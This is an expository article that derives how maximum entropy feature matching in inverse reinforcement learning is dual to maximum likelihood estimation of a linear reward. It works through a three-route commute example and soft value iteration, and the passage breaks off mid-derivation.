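# How maximum entropy feature matching becomes maximum likelihood estimation of a reward

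## What do feature matching and reward likelihood each try to do?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent can take in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used highway driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb, the number of lane changes and other factors. Abbeel and Ng were competent drivers, but they did not believe they could state the right weights for these factors. Demonstrating good driving is much easier, which is the practical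 reason to learn the reward from demonstrations.

Feature matching describes behaviour by a few measurable features and picks the most random behaviour whose average features equal the demonstrator's. Maximum likelihood estimation assumes that the demonstrator chooses better options more often, and finds the reward under which the recorded choices were most probable. Under the right conditions, these are two ways of approaching the same optimisation problem, even though only the second involves a reward.

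In a small example, ten drivers commute from the same suburb to the same office. Route A has no motorway stretches, route B has one and route C has two. One driver takes A, three take B and six take C, for a total of 15 stretches, or a mean of 1.5 per driver.

### The vocabulary, on three routes

A Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting over time, consists of states, actions, a distribution over starting states, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. It also has a horizon (a fixed number of steps), a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, or both. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The commute is close to the simplest case, with one decision at home, three actions, and a certain arrival at the office. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward function is unknown.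 Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as finding the reward that best explains the observed behaviour, given the rest of the process.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For the commute, it is three numbers that sum to one, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, such as home, route C, office. The demonstrator, or expert, is the agent whose recorded behaviour we want to explain. Here we treat the ten drivers as a single demonstrator who chose A, B and C with those frequencies.

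Features, written φ(s, a), are numbers that describe a state and action. The commute has one feature, the count of motorway stretches. Real applications have more. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) described taxi routes in Pittsburgh by 22 counts, covering miles driven on each class of road and the number of turns of each kind. The feature expectation of a policy π, written μ(π), is the expected sum of the features along a trajectory. In the commute example, a policy that picks each of the three routes with equal probability has a feature expectation of 1. The empirical feature expectation is the average of this sum over the demonstrations, which is 1.5 for the ten drivers.

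A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), where theta (θ) is the weight vector. In the commute example, θ is a single number, the value the driver places on each stretch of motorway. At θ = 2, the reward is 4 for route C, 2 for B and 0 for A.

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a probability distribution is, with natural logarithms used throughout. The entropy would be zero if every driver took the same route. An even three-way split has the maximum entropy, log 3 or about 1.10, and the ten drivers' split has 0.90. For a sequence of decisions, the corresponding quantity is the causal entropy, the expected sum over time steps of the entropy of the action choice given the current state.

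Likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the recorded data, treated as a function of the model's parameters. A model that assigns probability 1/3 to each route gives the ten recorded choices a log-likelihood of 10 × log(1/3), or −10.99. A model that uses the drivers' observed frequencies gives log(0.1 × 0.3³ × 0.6⁶), or −8.98, which is a better fit because it is higher.

### Equal features, equal reward

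Abbeel and Ng observed that a learner can do as well as the demonstrator without ever finding out what the demonstrator's reward is. Suppose that the true reward is linear in known features, with unknown weights θ, and that the learner has found a policy π whose feature expectation equals the demonstrator's, μ(E). Then

expected reward of π = θ·μ(π) = θ·μ(E) = expected reward of the demonstrator.

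The outer equalities hold because expectation is linear, so the fixed weights come out of the average. The middle one holds because the feature averages match. The argument works for every θ. For example, a policy that takes B half the time and C half the time averages 1.5 motorway stretches, as the ten drivers do. If a stretch is worth 2, the policy and the drivers both earn 3 on average. If drivers dislike motorways and a stretch is worth −1, both earn −1.5.

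The converse also holds. If the two policies' feature expectations differ by a nonzero vector d, then under the reward with weights θ = d, their expected rewards differ by d·d > 0. So two policies perform equally under every linear reward if and only if their feature expectations match.

A near match gives nearly equal reward. Abbeel and Ng bound the difference in reward by the length of θ times the distance between the two feature expectations, so if the absolute weights sum to at most 1 and the distance is at most ε, the rewards differ by at most ε. (They discount later steps, which doesn't change the argument.) They also show how many demonstrations suffice when the learner has to estimate μ(E) from samples. For k features with values between 0 and 1, a discount factor γ and a failure probability δ, the number is 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ). With one feature, a single decision (γ = 0), a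 tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 740 trajectories, far more than ten drivers would provide.

The guarantee depends on the features capturing everything the drivers value. Suppose that route A runs along a lake and that every driver values the view at 5. The ten drivers then get an average of 0.5 from the view, while the policy that mixes B and C gets nothing from it, even though the motorway counts still match. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward differs from a linear one by a bounded amount, their learner's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest difference.

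They also gave an algorithm for finding a match. It starts a list with an arbitrary policy. It then finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every listed policy by the widest margin, adds an optimal policy for those weights to the list, and repeats until the margin is small. Finally, it mixes the listed policies by picking one at random before each trajectory and following it throughout. It sets the probabilities to bring the average features as close as possible to the demonstrator's. In the commute example, suppose the list starts with "always A". The demonstrator drives more motorway than that, so a positive weight gives the widest margin, and the optimal policy for that weight is "always C". Picking "always A" a quarter of the time and "always C" three quarters of the time averages 1.5 motorway stretches, and the algorithm stops.

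### What matching leaves undecided

The result is an odd imitation. Three of the ten drivers took B, and the mixture never does. Nothing in the matching condition rules this out, because one equation for the mean, together with the requirement that probabilities sum to one, cannot fix three probabilities. Any share of C between 0.5 and 0.75 has exactly one completion that averages 1.5:

| Behaviour | A | B | C | Mean stretches | Entropy |
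|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| The ten drivers | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| A and C only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.56 |

The demonstrations don't uniquely determine the reward weights either. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. All behaviour then earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. If all ten drivers had taken C, any positive θ, whether 0.01 or 1,000, would have made their choice optimal, and so would zero.

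The problem is worse with the drivers' actual choices. Only C is optimal for any positive θ, and only A is optimal for any negative θ. Their whole mixed record is optimal only when θ is zero, which gives no information about what the drivers like. This is typical of imperfect demonstrations. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) point out in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* that usually no optimal policy matches the demonstrated feature counts, while many random policies do.

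Ng and Russell's own solution was to prefer rewards that separate the observed policy as widely as possible from its alternatives, and later margin methods follow the same idea. This approach needs a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores clearly higher than the alternatives, and no such reward exists for the ten drivers. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tried a margin method on a simulated helicopter with five deliberately imperfect hovering demonstrations. It did poorly because no cost function had an optimal trajectory that matched the demonstrated features.

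### Choosing by entropy or by likelihood

The entropy remedy keeps the matching condition and chooses the behaviour with the highest entropy among those that satisfy it. This rule comes from physics. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, recast statistical mechanics as inference from partial information and argued that the maximum entropy distribution is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues applied the principle to demonstrated behaviour. On the commute, the highest entropy compatible with a mean of 1.5 is about 0.901, and the mix that reaches it is very close to the drivers' own. The mix of A and C alone has much lower entropy because it excludes B, and a mean of 1.5 is no evidence that nobody uses B.

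Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also present an argument for maximum entropy based on a forecasting game. A forecaster announces probabilities and incurs a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. An adversary picks the true distribution from all those consistent with the known averages. The maximum entropy distribution minimises the forecaster's worst-case expected loss. A forecaster who had announced the mix of A and C would face an infinite loss as soon as one driver took B. The argument justifies maximum entropy as a way of forecasting with little information, but it is not evidence that drivers are as random as their averages permit.

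The likelihood remedy instead assumes that the demonstrator chooses by softmax, so the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. With θ = 1, a driver is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely to take C as B, and B as A. Every θ now gives a definite probability to the ten recorded choices, and the best θ is the one that makes this probability highest. The log-likelihood is −10.99 at θ = 0, −9.08 at θ = 1 and −11.43 at θ = 2, so the best θ lies between 0 and 2. The zero reward no longer explains the choices perfectly, since it predicts equal use of all three routes, and the drivers who took A or B now provide evidence about how strong the preference for motorways is. Some ambiguity about the reward remains under both remedies. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) is a later treatment of the likelihood approach for rewards linear in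 known features.

"Softmax in the value" is ambiguous when decisions follow one another, because the value of a turn depends on what the driver does afterwards. Some early models used the value of behaving optimally from then on. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) objected with an example of three equally good paths, one of which branches off at the first junction while the other two share a road and split later. A softmax over optimal values treats the options at each junction as tied, so it gives the path that branches off first 50% and the others 25% each. Maximum entropy over whole paths gives each a third. A softmax at each junction gives the same result if it uses the soft value, which is the best achievable expected reward plus entropy from a state onward. The shared road's soft value includes an extra log 2 for the choice still to come, which doubles the odds of taking that road.

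Ziebart and colleagues compared their model with the softmax in optimal values on data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, followed for 12 weeks. They extracted about 13,000 trips and kept 7,403 for testing. Their model gave the recorded routes an average log probability of −6.85, against −7.91 for the softmax, which makes a typical route nearly three times as probable under their model. The single most likely route under their model matched 78.8% of the distance, only slightly more than the softmax's 77.3%.

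The 2008 paper also links the remedies, crediting Jaynes with the result that maximising entropy under the feature constraints amounts to maximising the likelihood of the data under the resulting exponential distribution. It treats random transitions only approximately. The 2010 paper deals with them by replacing ordinary entropy with causal entropy, because a decision can depend only on what the agent has seen so far.

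### Lagrangians and dual problems

Lagrangian duality, a standard method for constrained optimisation, links feature matching to reward likelihood. For example, to maximise −(x² + y²) subject to x + y = 2, we can replace the constraint with a term weighted by a multiplier λ, which gives the Lagrangian L = −(x² + y²) + λ(x + y − 2). For a fixed λ, the unconstrained maximum of L is at x = y = λ/2, and its value there is the dual function, g(λ) = λ²/2 − 2λ. This value is never below the constrained maximum, because L equals the original objective wherever the constraint holds. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this upper bound. Here that is λ = 2, which gives x = y = 1 and g = −2, the same value as the constrained maximum. We can expect the two values to be equal when the objective is concave and the constraints are linear, under mild conditions. In feature matching, the objective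 is the entropy, and each feature has its own constraint and therefore its own multiplier. Gleave and Toyer show that these multipliers can serve as the weights θ of a linear reward.

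## Why does the most random behaviour with matched features maximise a likelihood?

The link is easiest to derive when the demonstrator chooses among finitely many trajectories and every action has a certain outcome. Choosing a sequence of actions then amounts to choosing a trajectory, so one probability p(τ) for each trajectory τ describes the behaviour completely. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of this distribution equals the causal entropy when transitions are deterministic, so the order of the decisions doesn't matter yet. Write φ(τ) for the sum of the features along τ, and φ̃ for the empirical feature expectation. The task is to

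maximise H(p) = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ)

subject to Σ p(τ) φ(τ) = φ̃ and Σ p(τ) = 1,

where each sum runs over all trajectories. This is the primal problem. Its unknowns are probabilities, and it contains no reward.

### From matched averages to exponential probabilities

In the Lagrangian L, let θ be the vector of multipliers for the features and ν the multiplier for the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Then

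L = H(p) + θ·(Σ p(τ) φ(τ) − φ̃) + ν(Σ p(τ) − 1).

Hold θ and ν fixed and look for the p that maximises L. A small increase in p(τ) changes the entropy at the rate −log p(τ) − 1, the feature term at the rate θ·φ(τ) and the last term at the rate ν. At the maximum these rates cancel:

−log p(τ) − 1 + θ·φ(τ) + ν = 0, so p(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) × exp(ν − 1).

The factor exp(ν − 1) is the same for every trajectory, and its only job is to make the probabilities sum to one. It must therefore equal 1/Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·φ(τ)) is the partition function. The result is

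p_θ(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ).

This is a maximum because the entropy is concave in p and the other terms are linear. The probabilities are also positive without a separate constraint.

The exponent θ·φ(τ) is the total linear reward along the trajectory, with the multipliers as weights. The exponential comes from the logarithm in the entropy, and the linear reward comes from constraining the averages of features, so the derivation doesn't need to assume a softmax demonstrator.

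The problem is also much smaller now, because p_θ has only one weight for each feature, whereas the primal has one unknown for each trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues represented the Pittsburgh road network with more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. There are far more possible routes than that, but 22 weights determine the probability of every route.

### The dual objective is the negative log-likelihood

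To get the dual function, put p_θ back into the Lagrangian. Since log p_θ(τ) = θ·φ(τ) − log Z(θ), the entropy of p_θ is log Z(θ) − θ·μ(p_θ), where μ(p_θ) is its feature expectation. The normalisation term is zero. What remains is

g(θ) = [log Z(θ) − θ·μ(p_θ)] + [θ·μ(p_θ) − θ·φ̃] = log Z(θ) − θ·φ̃.

Now start from the other end. Suppose that a demonstrator chooses trajectories with probabilities p_θ, and that we have N recorded trajectories τ₁ to τ_N. The negative mean log-likelihood is

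−(1/N) Σ log p_θ(τᵢ) = −(1/N) Σ [θ·φ(τᵢ) − log Z(θ)] = log Z(θ) − θ·φ̃.

Each demonstration contributes log Z(θ) minus its own reward to the negative log-likelihood. The log Z(θ) term is the same for every demonstration and the rewards average to θ·φ̃, so the average negative log-likelihood is log Z(θ) − θ·φ̃. This equals the dual objective at every θ, not only at the minimum, so every step that lowers the dual objective also raises the likelihood.

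This function depends on the data only through φ̃. If five of the ten drivers had taken B and the other five C, the mean would still be 1.5, and the log-likelihood at θ = 1 would still be −9.08.

The same distribution can have both the highest entropy and the highest likelihood because each maximum is taken over a different set. The entropy is the highest among distributions of any form that match the demonstrations' average features, and the likelihood is the highest among distributions of exponential form, whatever their average features. The solution belongs to both sets. Its log-probability for a trajectory is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the demonstrations and its own samples, which have the same average features, also have the same average log-probability. That average is minus the entropy, so high entropy does mean low average log-probability for the demonstrations,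 but no other distribution of exponential form gives them a higher one.

### Why the two optimal values are equal

A short proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(τ) log(p(τ)/q(τ)). This is the extra expected log loss of a forecaster who announces q when the true distribution is p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. Setting q = p_θ and rearranging gives

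H(p) + θ·μ(p) = log Z(θ) − KL(p‖p_θ).

The left side is the expected reward under p plus the entropy of p. Its maximum is the log-partition function, log Z(θ), and only p_θ reaches it. Therefore log Z(θ) is the soft value at the start, and p_θ is the soft-optimal policy written as a distribution over whole trajectories.

For any behaviour p that matches the features, μ(p) = φ̃, and the identity becomes

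H(p) = g(θ) − KL(p‖p_θ).

So for every θ, g(θ) is an upper bound on the entropy of any matching behaviour, and the gap equals that behaviour's divergence from p_θ. If p_θ* matches the features for some θ*, its gap is zero, so its entropy equals g(θ*). Every other matching behaviour has less entropy, because its divergence from p_θ* is positive. This θ* also minimises g, because g can never fall below the entropy of p_θ*. The primal maximum and the dual minimum therefore have the same value.

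The same identity proves that log Z is convex. For a fixed p, H(p) + θ·μ(p) is a straight line in θ, or a plane if there are several features, and log Z(θ) is the height of the highest of these lines at θ. For any two weights, the line that is highest at their midpoint equals log Z there and lies on or below log Z at both weights. Its height at the midpoint is the average of its heights at the two weights, so log Z at the midpoint is at most the average of log Z at the two weights. The same argument works for every other point between them, as the definition of convexity requires. The dual objective is also convex, because it subtracts only the linear term θ·φ̃ from log Z.

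*Inducing Features of Random Fields* (Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty, 1995) reaches the same conclusion by differentiating twice, one feature at a time. The curvature is the variance of the feature under the model, which is positive unless the feature is constant.

Convexity means that a search for θ cannot get stuck in a local minimum. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) concludes from this that, for policies with a linear reward, any θ at which the slope of the likelihood is zero is a global optimum. Here the slope of log Z is the model's feature expectation, so the slope of the dual objective is zero exactly when the model's expected features match those of the demonstrations.

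A finite θ* need not exist. If all ten drivers had taken C, the empirical mean would be 2, and the dual objective would be log(1 + e^(−θ) + e^(−2θ)). It is 0.41 at θ = 1 and 0.007 at θ = 5, and approaches zero as θ grows without reaching it. The only behaviour with a mean of 2 is "always C", whose entropy is zero, so the two optimal values still agree in the limit. But every finite θ gives A and B some probability. Della Pietra and colleagues therefore state their theorem for the exponential distributions together with their limits, and point out that it would be false without the limits.

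### The three routes, worked through

Let x = e^θ, the factor by which one more motorway stretch multiplies a route's probability. Routes A, B and C then have probabilities 1/Z, x/Z and x²/Z, with Z = 1 + x + x². Matching the mean requires

(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 1.5,

which simplifies to x² − x − 3 = 0. The positive solution is x = (1 + √13)/2, or about 2.303, so θ is about 0.834. The partition function is about 8.606, and the probabilities are about 0.116 for A, 0.268 for B and 0.616 for C. Their mean is 0.268 + 2 × 0.616 = 1.5.

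The three quantities that ought to agree do:

- The entropy of these probabilities is 0.250 + 0.353 + 0.298 = 0.901.
- The dual objective is log 8.606 − 1.5 × 0.834 = 2.152 − 1.251 = 0.901.
- The log-likelihood of the ten recorded choices is −9.01, so the negative mean is 0.901.

Other values of θ give a looser upper bound on the entropy. The bound is 1.099 at θ = 0, 0.908 at θ = 1 and 1.143 at θ = 2. Other behaviours with a mean of 1.5 fall short from below, each by its divergence from the fitted probabilities:

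| Behaviour with mean 1.5 | Entropy | Divergence from fitted | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C only | 0.562 | 0.339 | 0.901 |
| B and C only | 0.693 | 0.208 | 0.901 |
| The ten drivers | 0.898 | 0.003 | 0.901 |
| Fitted probabilities | 0.901 | 0 | 0.901 |

The fitted probabilities are close to the observed frequencies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, but not equal to them. For ten commutes, the model predicts 1.2 drivers on A, 2.7 on B and 6.2 on C. They differ because, in the exponential form, each additional motorway stretch multiplies a route's probability by the same factor, so the square of B's probability must equal the product of A's and C's. In the observed frequencies, the square is 0.09 and the product is 0.06, so the drivers took B slightly more often than any single weight on motorway stretches allows.

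The likelihood is therefore highest only among distributions of exponential form with this one feature. The drivers' observed frequencies give a higher log-likelihood, −8.98. Adding a second feature, equal to 1 on route B and 0 elsewhere, would let the model reach that value. Matching both averages makes the probabilities exactly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with weights of about 0.896 per stretch and 0.203 for B. The entropy then drops to 0.898, because the additional constraint rules out the more random fit.

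The second feature may not be worth having, because a discrepancy of a third of a driver in ten is poor evidence that drivers have a special preference for route B. Della Pietra and colleagues show that a model with one more feature than it has training examples can reproduce almost any sample but fails on cases it has not seen.

### The entropy belongs to the behaviour

This method picks a maximum entropy distribution over behaviour, not over reward functions, though the wording of some papers can suggest otherwise. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) describes the aim as finding a "most non-committal reward function", but goes on to explain that the reward should add no assumptions about the demonstrated behaviour.

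In the derivation, p is a distribution over complete trajectories. The 0.901 in the example is the entropy of a choice among three routes. The reward weight is a single number, 0.834, with no distribution or entropy.

The entropy is different from uncertainty about the reward, because more data can reduce that uncertainty without changing the entropy. Suppose a thousand drivers split in the same proportions as the ten. The mean is still 1.5, so the fitted weight is still 0.834 and the entropy is still 0.901, even though there is now a hundred times as much evidence about the drivers' reward.

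Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning does produce a distribution over rewards. It starts from prior probabilities for the possible rewards and updates them on the demonstrations. For example, if θ must be 0, 1 or 2, and each is equally probable beforehand, the probabilities after the ten recorded choices are about 12%, 80% and 8%. After a thousand drivers choose in the same proportions, θ = 1 has practically all of the probability. Gleave and Toyer note that this approach retains every reward compatible with the demonstrations, but that it is hard to scale and, as of 2022, had been demonstrated only in fairly simple environments. Maximum entropy methods return one estimate, without that information about uncertainty.

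### Translators, spellings and taxi drivers

The duality is older than its use in inverse reinforcement learning. *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* (Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra, 1996) explains it clearly for a practical audience. Its opening example also involves explaining an expert's decisions, those of a translator who renders the English word "in" as one of five French phrases. The features are yes-or-no facts about a choice and its context, and the model must reproduce how often each occurs in the sample. For example, the translator chose "dans" or "à" half of the time, so the model must do the same.

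Berger and colleagues follow the steps above, from the constrained problem to the Lagrangian, the exponential form and the dual, and then observe that the dual function is the log-likelihood of the exponential model. (Their definition of the dual gives log Z minus the weighted averages, as here, but their printed formula has the opposite sign, and they maximise it. The solution is the same.) They regard the result as an additional argument for maximum entropy, since a reader unconvinced by the principle may still accept maximum likelihood. That argument is limited because the maximum entropy model has the highest likelihood only among models of the same exponential form, and the usual reason for choosing that form is maximum entropy.

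Their model is also conditional. It gives the probability of a translation in a particular context, with a separate normalising constant for each context, and takes the contexts' frequencies from the data. A driver at a junction resembles a translator in a context, except that the driver's earlier choices determine which junctions come up later.

For the proof, Berger and colleagues rely on a general theorem of constrained optimisation and refer to the work of Della Pietra and colleagues, who prove the duality from scratch. Della Pietra and colleagues call the result "well known, although perhaps not quite in this packaging". At the centre of their proof is an equation that they compare to the theorem of Pythagoras. If q* is the solution, p any distribution with matched features and q any distribution of exponential form, then

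KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖q*) + KL(q*‖q).

When p is the ten drivers' frequencies, this splits the misfit of any θ into two parts. At θ = 1, the divergence of the drivers from the model is about 0.010. Of this, 0.003 is the divergence of the drivers from the best exponential model, which no choice of θ can remove. The other 0.006 comes from using θ = 1 instead of θ = 0.834.

Their own application was the spelling of English words. The first feature the algorithm picked out was whether a character is a lower-case letter, as most are. This feature received a weight of about 1.944, which makes a string with a lower-case letter in a given position about seven times as likely as an otherwise identical string without one there.

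Ziebart and colleagues apply maximum entropy to paths through a decision process instead of words and strings. Their earlier extended abstract gives the primal problem in its bare form, with probabilities proportional to exp(−w·f), so the weights w are costs. Their 2008 paper changes the sign and uses rewards instead of costs. The function it maximises, the log-likelihood, is concave in standard terms, although the paper calls it convex. The negative of the log-likelihood, which is the dual objective, is convex.

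When the choices are paths rather than strings, Z becomes an infinite sum if the paths can be arbitrarily long. Ziebart and colleagues warn that this sum may diverge even when every reward is negative. For example, if a junction has two loops that lead back to it, each with a reward of −0.5, there are 2ⁿ ways to go round n times, each with weight e^(−0.5n). The total weight of n laps is about 1.21ⁿ, which grows without limit because the number of paths increases faster than their weights shrink. A finite horizon avoids the problem.

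The mathematics was therefore available before 2008, and the new step was to interpret θ as a demonstrator's reward. The duality alone doesn't support that interpretation, because it applies equally to the weight on lower-case letters in a model of English words, and that weight isn't a reward. We can call 0.834 the value that drivers place on a motorway stretch only if we also assume that drivers choose by softmax and care about nothing else that differs between the routes.

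### Starting from a reference distribution

Maximum entropy treats all trajectories as equally probable until the features say otherwise. Often there is a better starting point, such as traffic counts from before the study. Della Pietra and colleagues already allow for one in their theorem. Let q(τ) be a reference distribution, and replace "maximise the entropy" by "minimise KL(p‖q)", under the same constraints. The derivation barely changes. The condition for an optimum has an extra log q(τ), and the solution is

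p_θ(τ) = q(τ) exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ q(τ) exp(θ·φ(τ)).

If the reference distribution q is the same for all n trajectories, KL(p‖q) = log n − H(p), so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the entropy. For other choices of q, minimising the divergence with matched features still maximises a likelihood. The log-likelihood then includes the average of log q over the demonstrations, which doesn't depend on θ. q must give positive probability to every trajectory in the data, because no reward can raise a probability of zero.

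The choice of reference affects the estimated reward. Suppose drivers first choose between route A and a road towards the motorway, and that road later divides into B and C. A driver who picks at random at each junction takes A half the time and B and C a quarter each. With these probabilities as q, the matching condition becomes x² − x − 6 = 0, so x = 3 and θ = log 3, or about 1.10. The fitted probabilities are 2/14, 3/14 and 9/14. They give the same mean as before, 1.5, but the estimated value of a motorway stretch has risen from 0.834 to 1.10. The random driver uses the motorway less than someone who picks evenly among the three routes, so explaining the same average requires a stronger preference for the motorway.

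Snoswell and colleagues use this formulation to compare two methods. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the environment's transitions combined with a baseline policy as its reference. The maximum entropy method of 2008 is the same problem with the transitions alone as the reference. If all trajectories have the same length, this is equivalent to using a baseline that picks actions uniformly at random. The lengths differ in the two-junction commute, where A takes one decision and B and C take two, so the uniform baseline changed the estimate.

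With deterministic transitions, Snoswell and colleagues' reference distribution gives every possible trajectory the same weight, and the problem reduces to the one at the start of this derivation. With random transitions, it weights each trajectory by the probability of its outcomes. This gives an exact derivation of a formula that the 2008 paper reached by approximation. But the solution then reweights outcomes as well as actions, even though a driver, for example, can choose a road but not whether there is an accident on it.

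## How does the duality work for step-by-step decisions with random transitions?

When outcomes are random, the demonstrator controls only the choice of action in each state. The unknowns of the primal problem are then the action probabilities π_t(a|s), one for each step t, state s and action a, instead of the probabilities of whole trajectories. For a finite horizon, the task is to

maximise H(π) = E_π[−Σ log π_t(a_t|s_t)]

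subject to μ(π) = φ̃, and Σ π_t(a|s) = 1 for every state and step.

Here E_π is the average over the trajectories that π produces in the environment, and H(π) is the causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole trajectories equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximising trajectory entropy would therefore be wrong, because it would favour actions merely for having unpredictable outcomes.

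In the two-junction commute, drivers choose between route A and the road towards the motorway before they choose between B and C. Suppose the commute is now random because an accident has closed the last stretch of C on one morning in five. Drivers find out only at the second junction, and then they have to take B. The demonstrator still averages 1.5 motorway stretches.

A policy now consists of two numbers: m, the probability of heading for the motorway, and c, the probability of taking C when it is open. The mean number of stretches is m(1 + 0.8c), which is at most 1.8. The causal entropy is h(m) + 0.8m × h(c), where h is the entropy of a two-way choice. The accident adds nothing to the causal entropy because it is not a choice.

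### From the Lagrangian to the soft-optimal policy

The Lagrangian again has a vector of multipliers θ for the features. The probabilities must now sum to one in every state at every step, so each of these requirements has its own multiplier, ν_t(s):

L = H(π) + θ·(μ(π) − φ̃) + Σ ν_t(s)(Σ π_t(a|s) − 1).

The outer sum runs over steps and states and the inner one over actions. Gleave and Toyer differentiate L with respect to a single action probability. A small increase in π_t(a|s) makes a difference only on trajectories that are in state s at step t, which have total probability ρ_t(s), and it can't affect anything that happened earlier. On those trajectories it adds the value of taking action a,

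Q_t(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + the expected reward and entropy of all later steps.

It also changes the entropy of the choice itself, at the rate −log π_t(a|s) − 1, as in the trajectory problem. At the maximum, the effects cancel:

ρ_t(s) × [Q_t(s, a) − log π_t(a|s) − 1] + ν_t(s) = 0.

Dividing by ρ_t(s) and solving for the probability gives

π_t(a|s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)), where V_t(s) = 1 − ν_t(s)/ρ_t(s).

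V_t(s) is the same for every action in the state, so, like log Z in the trajectory problem, it must make the probabilities sum to one:

V_t(s) = log Σ exp Q_t(s, a),

with the sum over actions. This is the log-sum-exp formula.

V_t(s) is also the soft value. Rearranging the formula for the policy gives Q_t(s, a) − log π_t(a|s) = V_t(s), so the value of an action plus its contribution to the entropy comes to V_t(s), whichever action the agent takes. The expected reward and entropy from s onward are therefore V_t(s), and the expression for Q simplifies to

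Q_t(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) V_{t+1}(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′. At the last step only the reward remains. We can now compute every soft value by starting at the last step and working backwards, without listing any trajectories. Ordinary value iteration, the standard method for finding an optimal policy, is the same calculation with the largest Q in place of the log-sum-exp.

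The normalisation multipliers are the soft values in another form, since ν_t(s) = ρ_t(s)(1 − V_t(s)). The trajectory problem had only one such multiplier, which fixed the constant Z, but here each state and step has its own, and together they contain the whole solution of the planning problem.

We can divide by ρ_t(s) only for states that the policy can reach. The soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability, so it can reach every state that any policy can reach. In the other states, the action probabilities affect neither the features nor the entropy.

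### The commute, worked backwards

Matching a mean of 1.5 in the commute with accidents requires θ of about 1.272. Starting from the junction, the calculation runs as follows:

- When C is open, B is worth 1.272 and C is worth 2.543. The soft value is log(e^1.272 + e^2.543) = 2.790, and drivers take C with probability 0.781.
- When C is closed, there is only one action, so the soft value is 1.272.
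- At home, the road towards the motorway is worth 0.8 × 2.790 + 0.2 × 1.272 = 2.486, and route A is worth 0. The soft value is log(1 + e^2.486) = 2.566, and drivers head for the motorway with probability 0.923.

The mean is 0.923 × (1 + 0.8 × 0.781) = 1.5. Without accidents, the same mean gave a weight of 0.834. The estimate is higher now because drivers who average 1.5 stretches despite the closures must want the motorway more.

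The recursion combines the options at the junction by log-sum-exp, because the driver chooses among them, but it takes a probability-weighted average over whether the road is open or closed, because the driver doesn't control that. The trajectory problem with the transitions as its reference gave a different distribution, which reweights outcomes as well as actions. That distribution would use log-sum-exp for both, and would value the road towards the motorway at log(0.8 × e^2.790 + 0.2 × e^1.272), or 2.620 instead of 2.486. At the same θ, it would also imply that drivers who go that way find C closed on only 5% of mornings, although the true figure is 20%.

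Economists arrived at the same recursion from a different assumption. In their dynamic discrete choice models, each action gives the known reward plus a random perturbation that the agent can see but the analyst cannot, and the agent takes the best action. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, recall that this model and the maximum entropy model predict the same behaviour if the perturbations are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and variance π²/6 (here π is the number). The soft value is then the expected value of the best option before the agent sees the perturbations. When C is open, the junction is worth 2.790, more than C's own 2.543, because on some mornings the driver has a private reason to prefer B. On this reading, every driver optimises, and their choices look random only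 because the analyst can't see the perturbations.

### The dual objective

Let J*(θ) be the expected soft value at the start, averaged over starting states. It is the largest value of H(π) + θ·μ(π) that any policy can reach, so the dual objective is

g(θ) = J*(θ) − θ·φ̃.

This has the same form as before, with J* in place of log Z.

For g to be the dual function, the soft-optimal policy has to be a true maximum of the Lagrangian and not merely a point where its slope is zero. A short calculation settles this. Under the recursion, the reward for one step is

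θ·φ(s_t, a_t) = log π_θ(a_t|s_t) + V_t(s_t) − E[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})],

where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for θ. Take any policy π, add this up along its trajectories and average. Each expected next soft value cancels against the soft value at the following step, and only the one at the start survives, so θ·μ(π) = J*(θ) + E_π[Σ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)]. Adding the causal entropy of π to both sides gives

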